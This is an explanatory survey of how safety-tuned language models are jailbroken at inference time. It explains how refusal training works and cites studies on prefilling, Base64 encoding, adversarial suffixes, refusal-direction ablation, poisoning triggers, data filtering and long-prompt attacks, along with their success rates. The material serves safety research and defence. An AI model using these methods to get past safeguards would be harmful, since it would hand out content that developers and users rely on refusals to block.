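# Jailbreaking safety-tuned language models at inference time: why fixed weights still leave models open to attack

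## What is fixed and what the attacker controls

Jailbreaking a language model means getting it to give an answer that its developer trained it to refuse. Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers train them to refuse requests for help with, say, a weapon or a fraud, and the models refuse most of them. People still get the forbidden answers from models in everyday use, without breaking into any computers or altering the model. Sending text is enough because of the way a language model produces an answer.

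### From weights to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is several. The context is all the text the model reads before producing its next token. In a chat service, it usually begins with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), followed by the earlier turns of the conversation, including the model's own replies. It also contains the user's latest message and often documents or web pages that the service has fetched. The model uses the context to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and this list of probabilities is called the next-token distribution. The computation uses billions of numbers called weights, which are set during training. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference, and it does not change the weights.

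Software then picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the context and runs the model again, until a token comes up that ends the answer. The probability of a whole answer $y = (y_1, \ldots, y_n)$ to an input $x$ is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights. Each factor depends on the tokens already chosen, so the opening words strongly affect the rest of the answer. An answer that opens with an apology will probably continue as a refusal, and one that opens with the first step of a list will probably continue with the second.

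Taking the likeliest token every time is called greedy decoding. Most chat services sample instead, which means drawing the token at random in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature, $T$, reshapes the distribution before the draw. If a token $v$ has probability $p_v$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$q_v = \frac{p_v^{1/T}}{\sum_u p_u^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the distribution is unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens more strongly, and higher ones flatten the distribution. Suppose only two openings are possible, a refusing one at 98% and a compliant one at 2%. With the same weights, the compliant opening rises to 12.5% at temperature 2 and falls to about 0.04% at temperature 0.5.

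The 98% in this invented example would come from training, which has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of a huge amount of raw text, much of it from the internet, and picks up whatever the text contains, including chemistry and fraud. A taxonomy of attacks on AI systems from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST (2025)) describes the usual second stage. The model trains on a smaller set of good answers written by people. People then compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training adjusts the weights towards answers that the second model scores highly. Safety tuning is the part of this process where the examples and comparisons favour refusing harmful requests, which moves probability from harmful answers to refusals. NIST notes that attackers can later try to recover the capabilities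 that safety tuning curbed, which they could hardly do if the tuning had erased them.

### A fixed function with a free input

Let $H$ be the set of answers that count as harmful. The chance that the model gives one of them is

$$h(x) = \sum_{y \in H} P_\theta(y \mid x)$$

At a given temperature, fixed weights determine $h(x)$ for every possible $x$, but not which $x$ arrives or which $y$ the model samples. Safety tuning can make $h(x)$ tiny for the requests that developers trained on and for similar ones. Developers cannot check the rest, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ inputs of just twenty tokens, and almost all of them are gibberish that no one would think to test.

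Adding apparently meaningless words to a request can get a model to answer when it would otherwise refuse. In an example from *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026), Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, refuses to explain how to steal someone's identity. When a string of such words follows the same request, the model answers with a numbered list. The weights are the same in both exchanges.

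The same input can produce different responses by chance. For *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each request twenty times, with five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draw) at each of four temperatures. Another language model, acting as judge, labelled each response a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label. Most responses were still refusals, and the instability was worst for requests for copyrighted text, where it is debatable whether an answer does harm. All 15 requests about self-harm counted as stable. Between 5% and 12% of requests changed label even at temperature 0, where greedy decoding should give the same answer every time. Larsen attributes these changes to rounding differences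 in the graphics processors and to inconsistency in the judge, so in practice even the fixed function is fixed only up to small numerical errors.

### The attacker's four resources

An attacker who cannot touch the weights still controls four things: the input, the number of attempts, the use of feedback, and time.

The input gives the attacker the most freedom, and the amount of text it can hold has grown. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2, launched in November 2026, has a context window of one million tokens, enough for several novels. The developer controls the system prompt, so the attacker does not control the whole context, but the model receives the system prompt and the user's text in one stream.

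Each attempt is a query, which consists of one request and the response it returns. An attacker can repeat the same request or vary it slightly, and needs only one success. Some interfaces return several answers to a single request. AI/ML API's *gpt 5.2*, a reseller's documentation for an older OpenAI model, describes a setting for the number of answers and warns that the customer pays for the tokens in all of them.

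Feedback is anything in a response that helps an attacker improve the next attempt, such as the wording of a refusal or an error message. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, when a classifier (a separate model that flags harmful exchanges) blocks a request to Claude Fable 5.1 on Amazon's cloud service, the reply includes the category of the restriction. Honest customers need that information to handle blocked requests, but an attacker can also use it to identify which barrier the request hit.

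The time an attacker has to work on the same target depends on how often the provider changes it. AWS has committed to offering Claude Fable 5.1 for at least a year from its launch in September 2026. A fixed model keeps customers' software working, but it also lets attackers keep using what they find. Chat products change more often. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records new versions of the model behind ChatGPT in August, October and November, so its weights are fixed only between updates. Providers can also change the filters around a model without changing its weights. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) notes that any particular jailbreak loses effect as vendors update models and filters, but the underlying vulnerability persists.

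### What counts as a jailbreak

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to give an answer its developers meant safety tuning to prevent. The survey *SoK* (2026) gives a formal version. It treats the safety-tuned model as a function $M$ from prompts to responses. The attacker starts from a harmful request $P_{\text{harm}}$ that the model would normally refuse and applies a transformation $\mathcal{T}$ to it. The attack succeeds if

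$$\text{Judge}\big(M(\mathcal{T}(P_{\text{harm}})),\, P_{\text{harm}}\big) = \text{true}$$

The judge compares the response with the original request and is not shown the transformed one, because the transformation may have made the request unrecognizable. This definition is based on the outcome, whereas NIST defines a jailbreak by intent, as an attack by the system's own user "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". NIST also counts restrictions that come only from a system prompt, such as an instruction to discuss only banking. Getting a recipe from a banking assistant would then be a jailbreak, even though safety tuning doesn't restrict recipes. The outcome-based definition is narrower and excludes such cases.

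NIST sorts attacks by the capability the attacker needs, which distinguishes jailbreaks from three related types of attack. A jailbreak needs only query access, meaning the attacker can send requests and read responses.

People most often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, complained that many people say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. In his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection attacks an application by joining untrusted text to a prompt that the application's developer wrote and trusts, while jailbreaking attacks the safety measures built into the model itself. The typical victim of prompt injection is the user. For example, a web page might contain hidden text telling an assistant to forward the reader's mail, and the assistant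 might comply because it receives instructions and data in the same stream. Safety tuning does not forbid forwarding mail. Injected text can also contain a jailbreak, and researchers use the terms loosely. Halder and colleagues use "prompt injection" for the string that got Llama to answer, which is a jailbreak in the sense used here.

Fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals, or editing its weights directly, requires what NIST calls model control. Either one replaces $\theta$ with different weights, so the model no longer computes the same function. Poisoning requires control of some of the training data and happens before the model is in service, but it can prepare for an attack at inference. An attacker can plant examples that teach the model to comply whenever a certain phrase appears, then type that phrase months later, when the model is in service. The phrase serves as a universal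 jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests.

### Three hard cases

A user can send a plain harmful request and raise only the temperature. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on prompts that each model refuses under greedy decoding. At temperature 2.0, an average of 91.9% of the refusals survived in any one sample. Over ten samples, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, produced at least one coherent answer that did not refuse. These figures count all lost refusals, including those on innocent questions that models refuse by mistake. A higher temperature does not always increase compliance. Larsen, who stopped at temperature 1.0, found the lowest rate of full answers there, 3.0%, and suspects that some responses had become too incoherent to be useful. Howard and colleagues used sampling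 methods that discard very unlikely tokens, which keeps the text readable at high temperatures. Raising the temperature is not in itself a jailbreak, because temperature is a setting and not part of the input. The request that eventually succeeds is a jailbreak of the simplest kind, in which $\mathcal{T}$ leaves the text unchanged and the temperature only alters its odds of success.

A user with a downloaded model can also alter its activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes while processing an input. According to research that Howard and colleagues cite, refusal in open chat models depends on a single direction among these numbers, and someone who can interfere with it can suppress refusals. The weights on disk don't change, so a definition based only on whether they changed would wrongly count this as a jailbreak. The altered model no longer computes $P_\theta(y \mid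 x)$, and adding the same fixed vector at one layer every time has the same effect as editing a weight. The case therefore belongs with weight editing, even though NIST's description of model control mentions only changes to parameters.

The remaining case, and the hardest to classify, is a user who asks a dozen harmless-looking questions and combines the answers into something dangerous. If the earlier questions lead the model to give a harmful answer at the end, the series is a jailbreak, which is why the definition includes the phrase "series of inputs". But if the model ought to give every answer and the user does the combining, this is misuse without a jailbreak, because no single response passes the judge's test and safety tuning has not failed at its task. The harm may be the same, however, and only a safeguard that looks across requests could detect the misuse.

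### Three levels of access

How much of this an attacker can do depends on how the provider offers the model.

| Access | What the attacker sees | What the attacker sets |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | The finished reply or a refusal | The user's messages and attachments |
| Programming interface | Replies, error codes, sometimes token probabilities | The system prompt and conversation history, sometimes sampling settings |
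| Downloaded weights | Every probability and internal state | Everything, including the weights |

The middle row has been changing. A programming interface lets a customer's software send requests directly, and NIST observes that such access varies in how much control it gives over generation and in how much it returns. According to the reseller's page, the older OpenAI model returns log probabilities (the logarithms of the next-token probabilities) for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. An attacker can use these to see a compliant opening become more likely while the model is still refusing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, returns no log probabilities and accepts no custom temperature. Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS accepts only a temperature of 1.0. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts a temperature setting, but Anthropic says that requests to Claude Haiku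 5.5 can fail if they set the temperature or prefill the answer. Prefilling means that the caller writes the first words of the answer and the model continues from there. In the product formula, this lets the caller choose $y_1$, $y_2$ and so on, where a refusal would normally begin.

Providers have also begun to restrict what callers can do with the conversation history. A caller's software usually sends the whole conversation to the API with each request, so it can rewrite earlier messages. Claude Fable 5.2 rejects a request that changes an earlier message but still includes reasoning the model produced after it. OpenAI and Anthropic present these changes as compatibility matters and don't mention jailbreaks, but the changes bring API callers' control somewhat closer to that of chat users.

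None of this applies to an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run. Its user can set the temperature, write the opening of the answer and read every internal state on a private machine, where no provider counts the queries. The user also has little need for a jailbreak, because fine-tuning can remove the refusals outright. Attackers of closed services can use open-weight models to develop their attacks. NIST notes that some inputs found by working on open weights also succeed against models that are reachable only through an interface.

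## What refusal training changes inside a model

Safety tuning cannot make a harmful answer impossible, partly because of what the training optimizes. Developers reward a model for answers that people prefer. They usually also penalize it for moving far from the model they started with, since otherwise it can drift into strange text that happens to score well. Let $P_0$ be the starting model, $r(x,y)$ the score of answer $y$ to input $x$, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. For each input, training tries to maximize

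$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,P_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The distribution that maximizes the whole expression is proportional to the old one, reweighted by the score:

$$P^*(y \mid x) \propto P_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

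A low score reduces the probability of a harmful answer, but never to zero. If the answer scores $10\beta$ below a refusal, its odds relative to the refusal fall by a factor of about 22,000. At best, training comes close to this optimum on inputs like those it used. On other inputs, the odds depend on how the adjusted weights generalize.

### Conflicting goals and uneven coverage

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in refusal training, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

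Competing objectives arise because a model learns to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt in which refusing goes against what the model learned from the first two. "Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" tested this on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming. GPT-4 complied with 3% of the requests when they were made plainly. When it was also told to open its answer with an enthusiastic phrase, it complied with 22%, probably because text that starts that way rarely turns into a refusal. With "Hello!" as the opening, the rate was only 6%. Instructions that ruled out the usual wording of a refusal worked on 25% of requests, and reversed versions of those instructions worked on none. The sample is small (22% is seven requests), and Claude v1.3 resisted the enthusiastic opening every time,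 but the controls show that the particular wording mattered, not just the presence of extra text.

Mismatched generalization arises because pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety tuning does. A model can therefore learn to follow instructions in formats that its safety tuning never covered. Wei and colleagues wrote requests in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and asked for answers in the same code. GPT-4 complied with 34% of them. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 3%, and 91% of its responses were unclear, mostly because it could not read the request. GPT-4 was easier to attack this way because it was more capable, so the researchers doubted that larger models alone would solve the problem.

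Each simple attack worked on a minority of requests, but combinations did far better. The best combination succeeded on 94% of the requests to GPT-4 and 81% of those to Claude v1.3. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model. On 317 new requests, at least one of the three strongest attacks succeeded on 96% for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude. Anthropic appears to have trained Claude v1.3 against harmful role play, and every role-play attack on it failed, but this gave no protection against the other attacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) presents a similar hypothesis, that attacks a model resists individually can still succeed when combined.

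Wei and colleagues had no access to the weights of the models they attacked, so they inferred both explanations by observing which prompts worked. Researchers with open-weight models have since been able to look inside them for what refusal training changes.

### Safety in the first few tokens

Safety tuning seems to work mostly through the opening words of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) sent 330 harmful instructions to Meta's safety-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the same model, which had only been pretrained, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For the base version of Google's Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Neither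 base model had any safety tuning, but both had learned from ordinary text that a refusal is rarely followed by the refused content, so a few tokens were enough to make them look safe.

Tuning could therefore achieve most of its effect by changing only those tokens. To see whether it had, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers that a jailbroken model had written and fed them to the tuned and base models one token at a time. At each position $k$ they measured

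$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,P_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

where $y_{<k}$ is the answer up to that point. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Once a harmful answer was under way, the tuned model predicted its continuation much as the base model did. The researchers call this shallow safety alignment.

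An extreme case shows why ordinary tests miss it. Split the probability of a harmful answer $h$ into its first token and the rest:

$$P_\theta(h \mid x) = P_\theta(h_1 \mid x)\; P_\theta(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

If tuning sets the first factor to zero and leaves the second at one, the model never produces $h$ unaided and passes any test that consists only of requests. But anyone who can supply $h_1$ gets the rest of $h$. Qi and colleagues showed this on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where prefilling the first five tokens of a harmful answer raised the ASR from near zero to 42.1%, and prefilling forty raised it to 57.0%.

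Training does little to teach the model anything deeper than opening with a refusal. People who write example answers do not start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse halfway through. In the later stage of training, the model is scored on answers it generates itself. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalized for continuing one.

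Qi and colleagues tried to correct this by writing the missing examples. They took 256 harmful requests and started each answer with a harmful passage of up to 100 tokens, then switched to a refusal. They trained the model further on these examples, mixed with ordinary requests to preserve helpfulness, and the attack success rate of prefilling fell to between 2.8% and 4.5%. The model lost little quality. Judges preferred its answers to those of a reference model 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before the extra training.

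Standard training apparently still has this weakness. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard preference training with a staged version on three models. Between tokens 20 and 100 of a harmful answer, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly on average, and it resisted prefilling better.

### A direction for refusal

Between layers, a language model represents each token as a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in these vectors. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted the average vector for the harmless ones from the average for the harmful ones. This gives a difference vector $r$ for each layer and token position, and they kept the one that controlled refusal best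 in a separate test. They could then remove that direction from any vector $v$ inside the model, or add it:

$$v' = v - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^{\top} v) \qquad\text{or}\qquad v' = v + r$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length one, so the first operation deletes the component of $v$ along $\hat{r}$. In 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, removing the direction made refusals of harmful requests much rarer, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

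Removing the direction changed little besides refusal, which makes it relevant here even though it is not a jailbreak. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on a broad knowledge test with the direction removed and 79.9% with it intact, though these scores don't show how capable a model remains after a jailbreak through its input. With the direction removed, all the models did somewhat worse on a test of truthfulness, which includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes that are close to what models refuse.

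The refusal direction also helps explain why adding a meaningless string to a harmful request can get a model to answer. Attackers find these strings, called adversarial suffixes, by automated search. Arditi and colleagues studied one suffix on one small Qwen model. The refusal direction showed up strongly at the last token when the request appeared alone or was followed by random text of the same length. With the suffix, it was about as weak as for a harmless request. The eight attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that contributed most to the direction normally attended to the harmful instruction, but with the suffix added, their attention shifted to the suffix. The researchers present these findings as preliminary.

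*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) still applies this method to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but a single direction now looks too simple to explain refusal. In the original results, removing the direction from Llama-2 7B gave an attack success rate of 79.9% without the default system prompt but only 22.6% with it, so something else was still producing refusals.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimization rather than averaging. In every model they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions in which all directions control refusal. A cone is the set of all combinations $\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n$ of perpendicular vectors $b_i$ with no negative weights. Even perpendicular directions might belong to one mechanism, because later layers can mix them. The researchers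 therefore counted two directions as independent only if removing one left the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed this test. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four of them together stopped more refusals than removing Arditi and colleagues' direction. Input text can also suppress these directions. Suffixes optimized partly to suppress one of them jailbroke the model 36% of the time.

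Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, partly reconcile these findings. They extracted a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. Typical cosine similarities between the directions were 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet pushing a model along almost any of the 11 made it refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusal. The effects of removing a direction varied more. Deleting one category's direction stopped 0% to 74% of refusals of harmful requests, depending on the model and the category, while deleting one computed from a mixture of all 11 stopped 70% to 87%. They conclude that refusals share a core of internal features and add others specific to the topic or style.

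A single direction therefore captures much of what most refusals have in common, but it does not justify assuming that there is only one way around them. Some work still makes a version of that assumption. For example, the barrier model of repeated sampling in Biroli's *Escaping Alignment* (2026) uses one flat boundary to separate safe text from unsafe text. The models in these studies are all open and mostly small, so the geometry may differ in the largest commercial models.

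### Where the explanations agree and conflict

All of these accounts imply that safety tuning mostly changes when a model uses abilities it already has. Refusal itself seems to partly predate the tuning. Joad and colleagues cite work by Kissane and colleagues (2024) in which base models refused a substantial share of requests. That fits Qi and colleagues' finding that base models continue sensibly when a response begins with an apology.

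The accounts differ in the attacks they predict. Competing objectives and shallow alignment both correctly predict that a compliant opening will unlock the rest of an answer. Mismatched generalization predicts that an encoded request will work, but shallow alignment alone does not, because the attacker has not changed the opening of the answer. Wei and colleagues found, however, that encoding only the request worked on 9% of requests to GPT-4 and asking only for an encoded answer worked on 6%, while doing both worked on 34%. When the answer is encoded, the model has no familiar place to write "I cannot", so the opening tokens seem to matter even here.

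Suffix attacks are harder for the shallow account to explain. Attackers usually optimize a suffix to make a compliant opening more likely, so deeper training should defeat it. Qi and colleagues found that deeper training cut the success rate of suffix attacks from 36.5% to 18.4% on one set of requests and from 65.6% to 19.0% on another, a much weaker effect than it had on prefilling. The attention shift that Arditi and colleagues observed suggests that this is because a suffix changes how the model processes the request before the answer begins, and teaching the model to recover midway through an answer does not undo that change.

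Researchers disagree most sharply over whether a jailbroken model fails to detect harm or detects it and answers anyway. Mismatched generalization suggests that detection fails on unfamiliar input. Several newer studies suggest that, at least for some attacks, the model detects the harm and still answers. According to the literature review in *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness, at the end of the user's request, and a separate one for refusal, at the tokens just after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place. *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B the two directions diverge most in the late layers, and hypothesizes that certain jailbreaks exploit this gap. Separate directions would also explain how a suffix could suppress the refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues found, when earlier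 work they cite had found the representation of harmfulness almost unaffected by suffixes.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signal of harm becomes clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. The signal is easy to read only if researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. So a shallowly tuned model may continue a harmful answer even when it contains enough information to stop.

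Strengthening the harm signal does not reliably bring refusals back. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested this on two models under prefilling attacks. Restoring the harm direction brought back refusals at rates 34 and 17 percentage points higher than a random vector of the same size did, but no setting restored them selectively under attack. The study recommends using the direction to monitor a model rather than to control it. Monitoring is reasonable if the signal survives the attack, but it would help much less with an input so unfamiliar that the harm signal never appears. Those inputs would require broader training, including attempts to train models to reason about safety rules before they answer.

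### Making the model unable to answer

If safety tuning leaves dangerous knowledge in a model, developers can instead try unlearning, which aims to remove the knowledge after pretraining, or data filtering, which aims to keep the model from acquiring it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) compared the two methods on knowledge related to biological weapons. It used a public set of test questions on subjects such as virology and genetic engineering as a stand-in for truly dangerous facts.

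The filter has two stages. It first flags any document that contains at least two keywords from a list, and a small classifier then removes the flagged documents that it classifies as being about the target subject. The stricter version skips the classifier and removes every flagged document, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main training set. The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. On questions about the target subject, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance when they had to rate each possible answer without seeing the others. Their scores on other subjects, and on school and college biology, did not noticeably fall.

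For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking, a leading method for suppressing knowledge after pretraining. It trains a model to make its internal vectors for harmful text perpendicular to their original directions while keeping those for harmless text unchanged. It did about as well as filtering on direct questions, but the protection quickly wore off when the researchers fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. That text could hardly have taught the model the biology it then got right, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted in the paper, describe fine-tuning as typically adding a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. Other unlearning methods have also proved easy to reverse, usually within a few hundred steps of further training.

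The filtered models lasted much longer, withstanding 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this takes fairly little computation, about 17 hours on two processors per run. They expect good training text to be harder to get, because the data and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. Training the models on false biology as well brought no clear improvement over filtering alone.

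Filtering training data limits what a jailbreak can achieve, because a model that stops refusing still lacks the facts that were filtered out. However, the attacker can supply those facts in the context. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and found that filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no model withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents.

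The researchers add that someone who can find the right document may not need the model. This is true of a simple fact, but less clearly true of a procedure. In a study described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of producing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading AI models as for those who had only the internet. These models already contained knowledge of biology, so the study does not show how much a filtered model with a search tool would help. But it suggests that a model's ability to explain and adapt information is a large part of the risk.

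Many harmful requests don't require rare knowledge. A model that can write a polite letter can also write a threatening one, and no filter could remove that ability without also removing the ability to write polite letters. Maini and colleagues (2025) and Li and colleagues (2025) filtered toxic and harmful text out of pretraining and then safety-tuned the models. Some of the resulting models were easier to attack through their input than unfiltered ones, perhaps because a model needs examples of harmful behaviour to learn what to refuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply.

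Even for precise facts, someone has to decide what to remove, and the same virology can be used to make weapons or vaccines. The UK AI Security Institute describes current models' chemistry and biology skills as dual-use for this reason. Those skills include troubleshooting failed experiments, where the institute found the best systems up to 90% better than human experts. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing test as their target, which avoided the question of what counts as too dangerous to keep. Their models were small and not trained as chatbots, so they cannot show what a leading model would lose. The team suggests that a provider could leave sensitive knowledge out of the weights and let the model look it up only when working for trusted users. A provider can do that with a closed service, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can supply the documents themselves.

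## How longer inputs can outweigh safety training

A long context can give a model facts that its training data lacked, but it can also make the model less likely to refuse. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) set out to prove that this weakness is unavoidable in a model with fixed weights. Under their assumptions, if safety tuning leaves any chance of a bad behaviour, some prompt will make that behaviour likely, and the prompt need not be very long. Most doubts about the proof concern these assumptions.

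### The mixture argument

The first assumption is that the model's probability for any text $s$ is a weighted average of two components:

$$P(s) = \alpha\, P_-(s) + (1-\alpha)\, P_+(s)$$

Here $P_-$ is a badly behaved component, $P_+$ is a well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad component before the model reads a prompt. Safety tuning makes $\alpha$ small. Wolf and colleagues motivate this split by noting that a model learns from many sources, some toxic and some polite, so its output is a blend of the text each source would produce. Sorting the sources into two groups gives the two components.

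The second assumption is that the bad component, $P_-$, stays bad whatever text comes before it. Wolf and colleagues imagine a score for every sentence, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The average score of sentences from $P_-$ must stay at or below some negative number $\gamma$ for any preceding text.

The third assumption is that the text of the two components differs. Suppose someone draws sentences $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ from the bad component. On average, each new sentence must be more probable under $P_-$ than under $P_+$ by at least a fixed margin $d$:

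$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P_-(s_{n+1} \mid s_1, \ldots, s_n)}{P_+(s_{n+1} \mid s_1, \ldots, s_n)}\right] > d \quad \text{for every } n$$

The margin, which Wolf and colleagues write as $\beta$, is the evidence, in nats, that each sentence gives about which component is generating the text. One nat multiplies the odds by $e$, or about 2.72.

The conclusion then follows from Bayes' rule. To predict the next sentence, the model conditions on the prompt, and this changes the weights of the components. After a prompt $s$, the odds of the bad component against the good one are

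$$\frac{w_-(s)}{w_+(s)} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term per sentence. Since the terms average more than $d$, at least one prompt of $n$ sentences satisfies

$$\log \frac{w_-(s)}{w_+(s)} > \log \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + n\,d$$

Training fixes the first term on the right, but the second grows with every sentence the attacker adds. A long enough prompt can therefore make the odds as high as the attacker likes, and the model then behaves almost exactly like its bad component. Wolf and colleagues prove that $\frac{1}{d}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$ sentences are enough to bring the model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$.

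Suppose $\alpha$ is one in a million and each sentence adds 0.5 nats of evidence, which multiplies the odds by about 1.65. The log odds start at −13.8 and rise by 0.5 per sentence, so they pass zero, where the odds are even, at the 28th sentence.

| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of the bad component |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.015% |
| 20 | 2.2% |
| 28 | 55% |
| 40 | 99.8% |

The model's behavior barely changes for most of the prompt, then shifts within about fifteen sentences. An attacker who can send the same prompt many times could stop at twenty sentences, because with a 2.2% chance per attempt, a hundred attempts would probably succeed at least once. If better safety tuning made the bad component a thousand times rarer, at one in a billion, the attacker would need only 14 more sentences, 42 instead of 28.

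Well-behaved text in the context makes an attack longer. Wolf and colleagues show that when a system prompt encourages good behaviour, the attacker has to write more, in proportion to the prompt's length. Refusals in a conversation have a similar effect because each one stays in the context as evidence for the good component, so the attacker has to write more in total than in a single prompt. Generating several answers and showing only the best-behaved one would add little protection. With 100 answers, the attacker in the example would need about nine more sentences.

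Wolf and colleagues tested parts of the theory on Llama 2 13B Chat. Nobody can extract the components from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and prompted the original with the copy's sentences. The original's output came to resemble the copy's after about three sentences, roughly as the theory predicted, and a default system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. They estimated that each sentence provided about 20 nats of evidence, far more than the 0.5 in the example. But the behaviours they tested were disagreeableness and opinions about immigration, and prompts may override a model's politeness much more easily than its refusal to explain how to make a weapon.

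### Objections to the premises

Any probability distribution can be split into two parts, so the mixture formula alone proves nothing. The argument depends on one part being bad after every possible prompt. Suppose a model ignores its prompt, and each sentence it writes has an independent one-in-a-million chance, $\alpha$, of being bad. Bad sentences are always possible and may be easy to tell from good ones, but no prompt makes them more likely. The theorem does not cover this model because it contains no always-bad component with a fixed weight. If it did, the chance of writing $n$ bad sentences in a row could not fall below that weight, but here the chance is $\alpha^n$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows.

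Real models respond to their prompts but may ignore parts of them. They may also move from bad text back to good, as a novel does when the villain leaves the scene. Chat training also gives little reason to expect exact Bayesian updating, since it rewards good answers to an input regardless of how probable the input was.

Wolf and colleagues accept that the mixture is only one way to model a language model as containing several personas. To support it, they cite Andreas (2022), which shows that language models infer behaviours from a text and continue them. Their Llama experiment also suggests that a safety-tuned model can behave somewhat like a mixture, although the experiment relied on a copy they had trained for the purpose. This evidence makes it plausible that bad text in a prompt accumulates influence, but does not prove that any particular model must give way. The conference slides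 for *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* omit the conditions and state that a model with frozen weights "can always be misaligned with a sufficiently long prompt".

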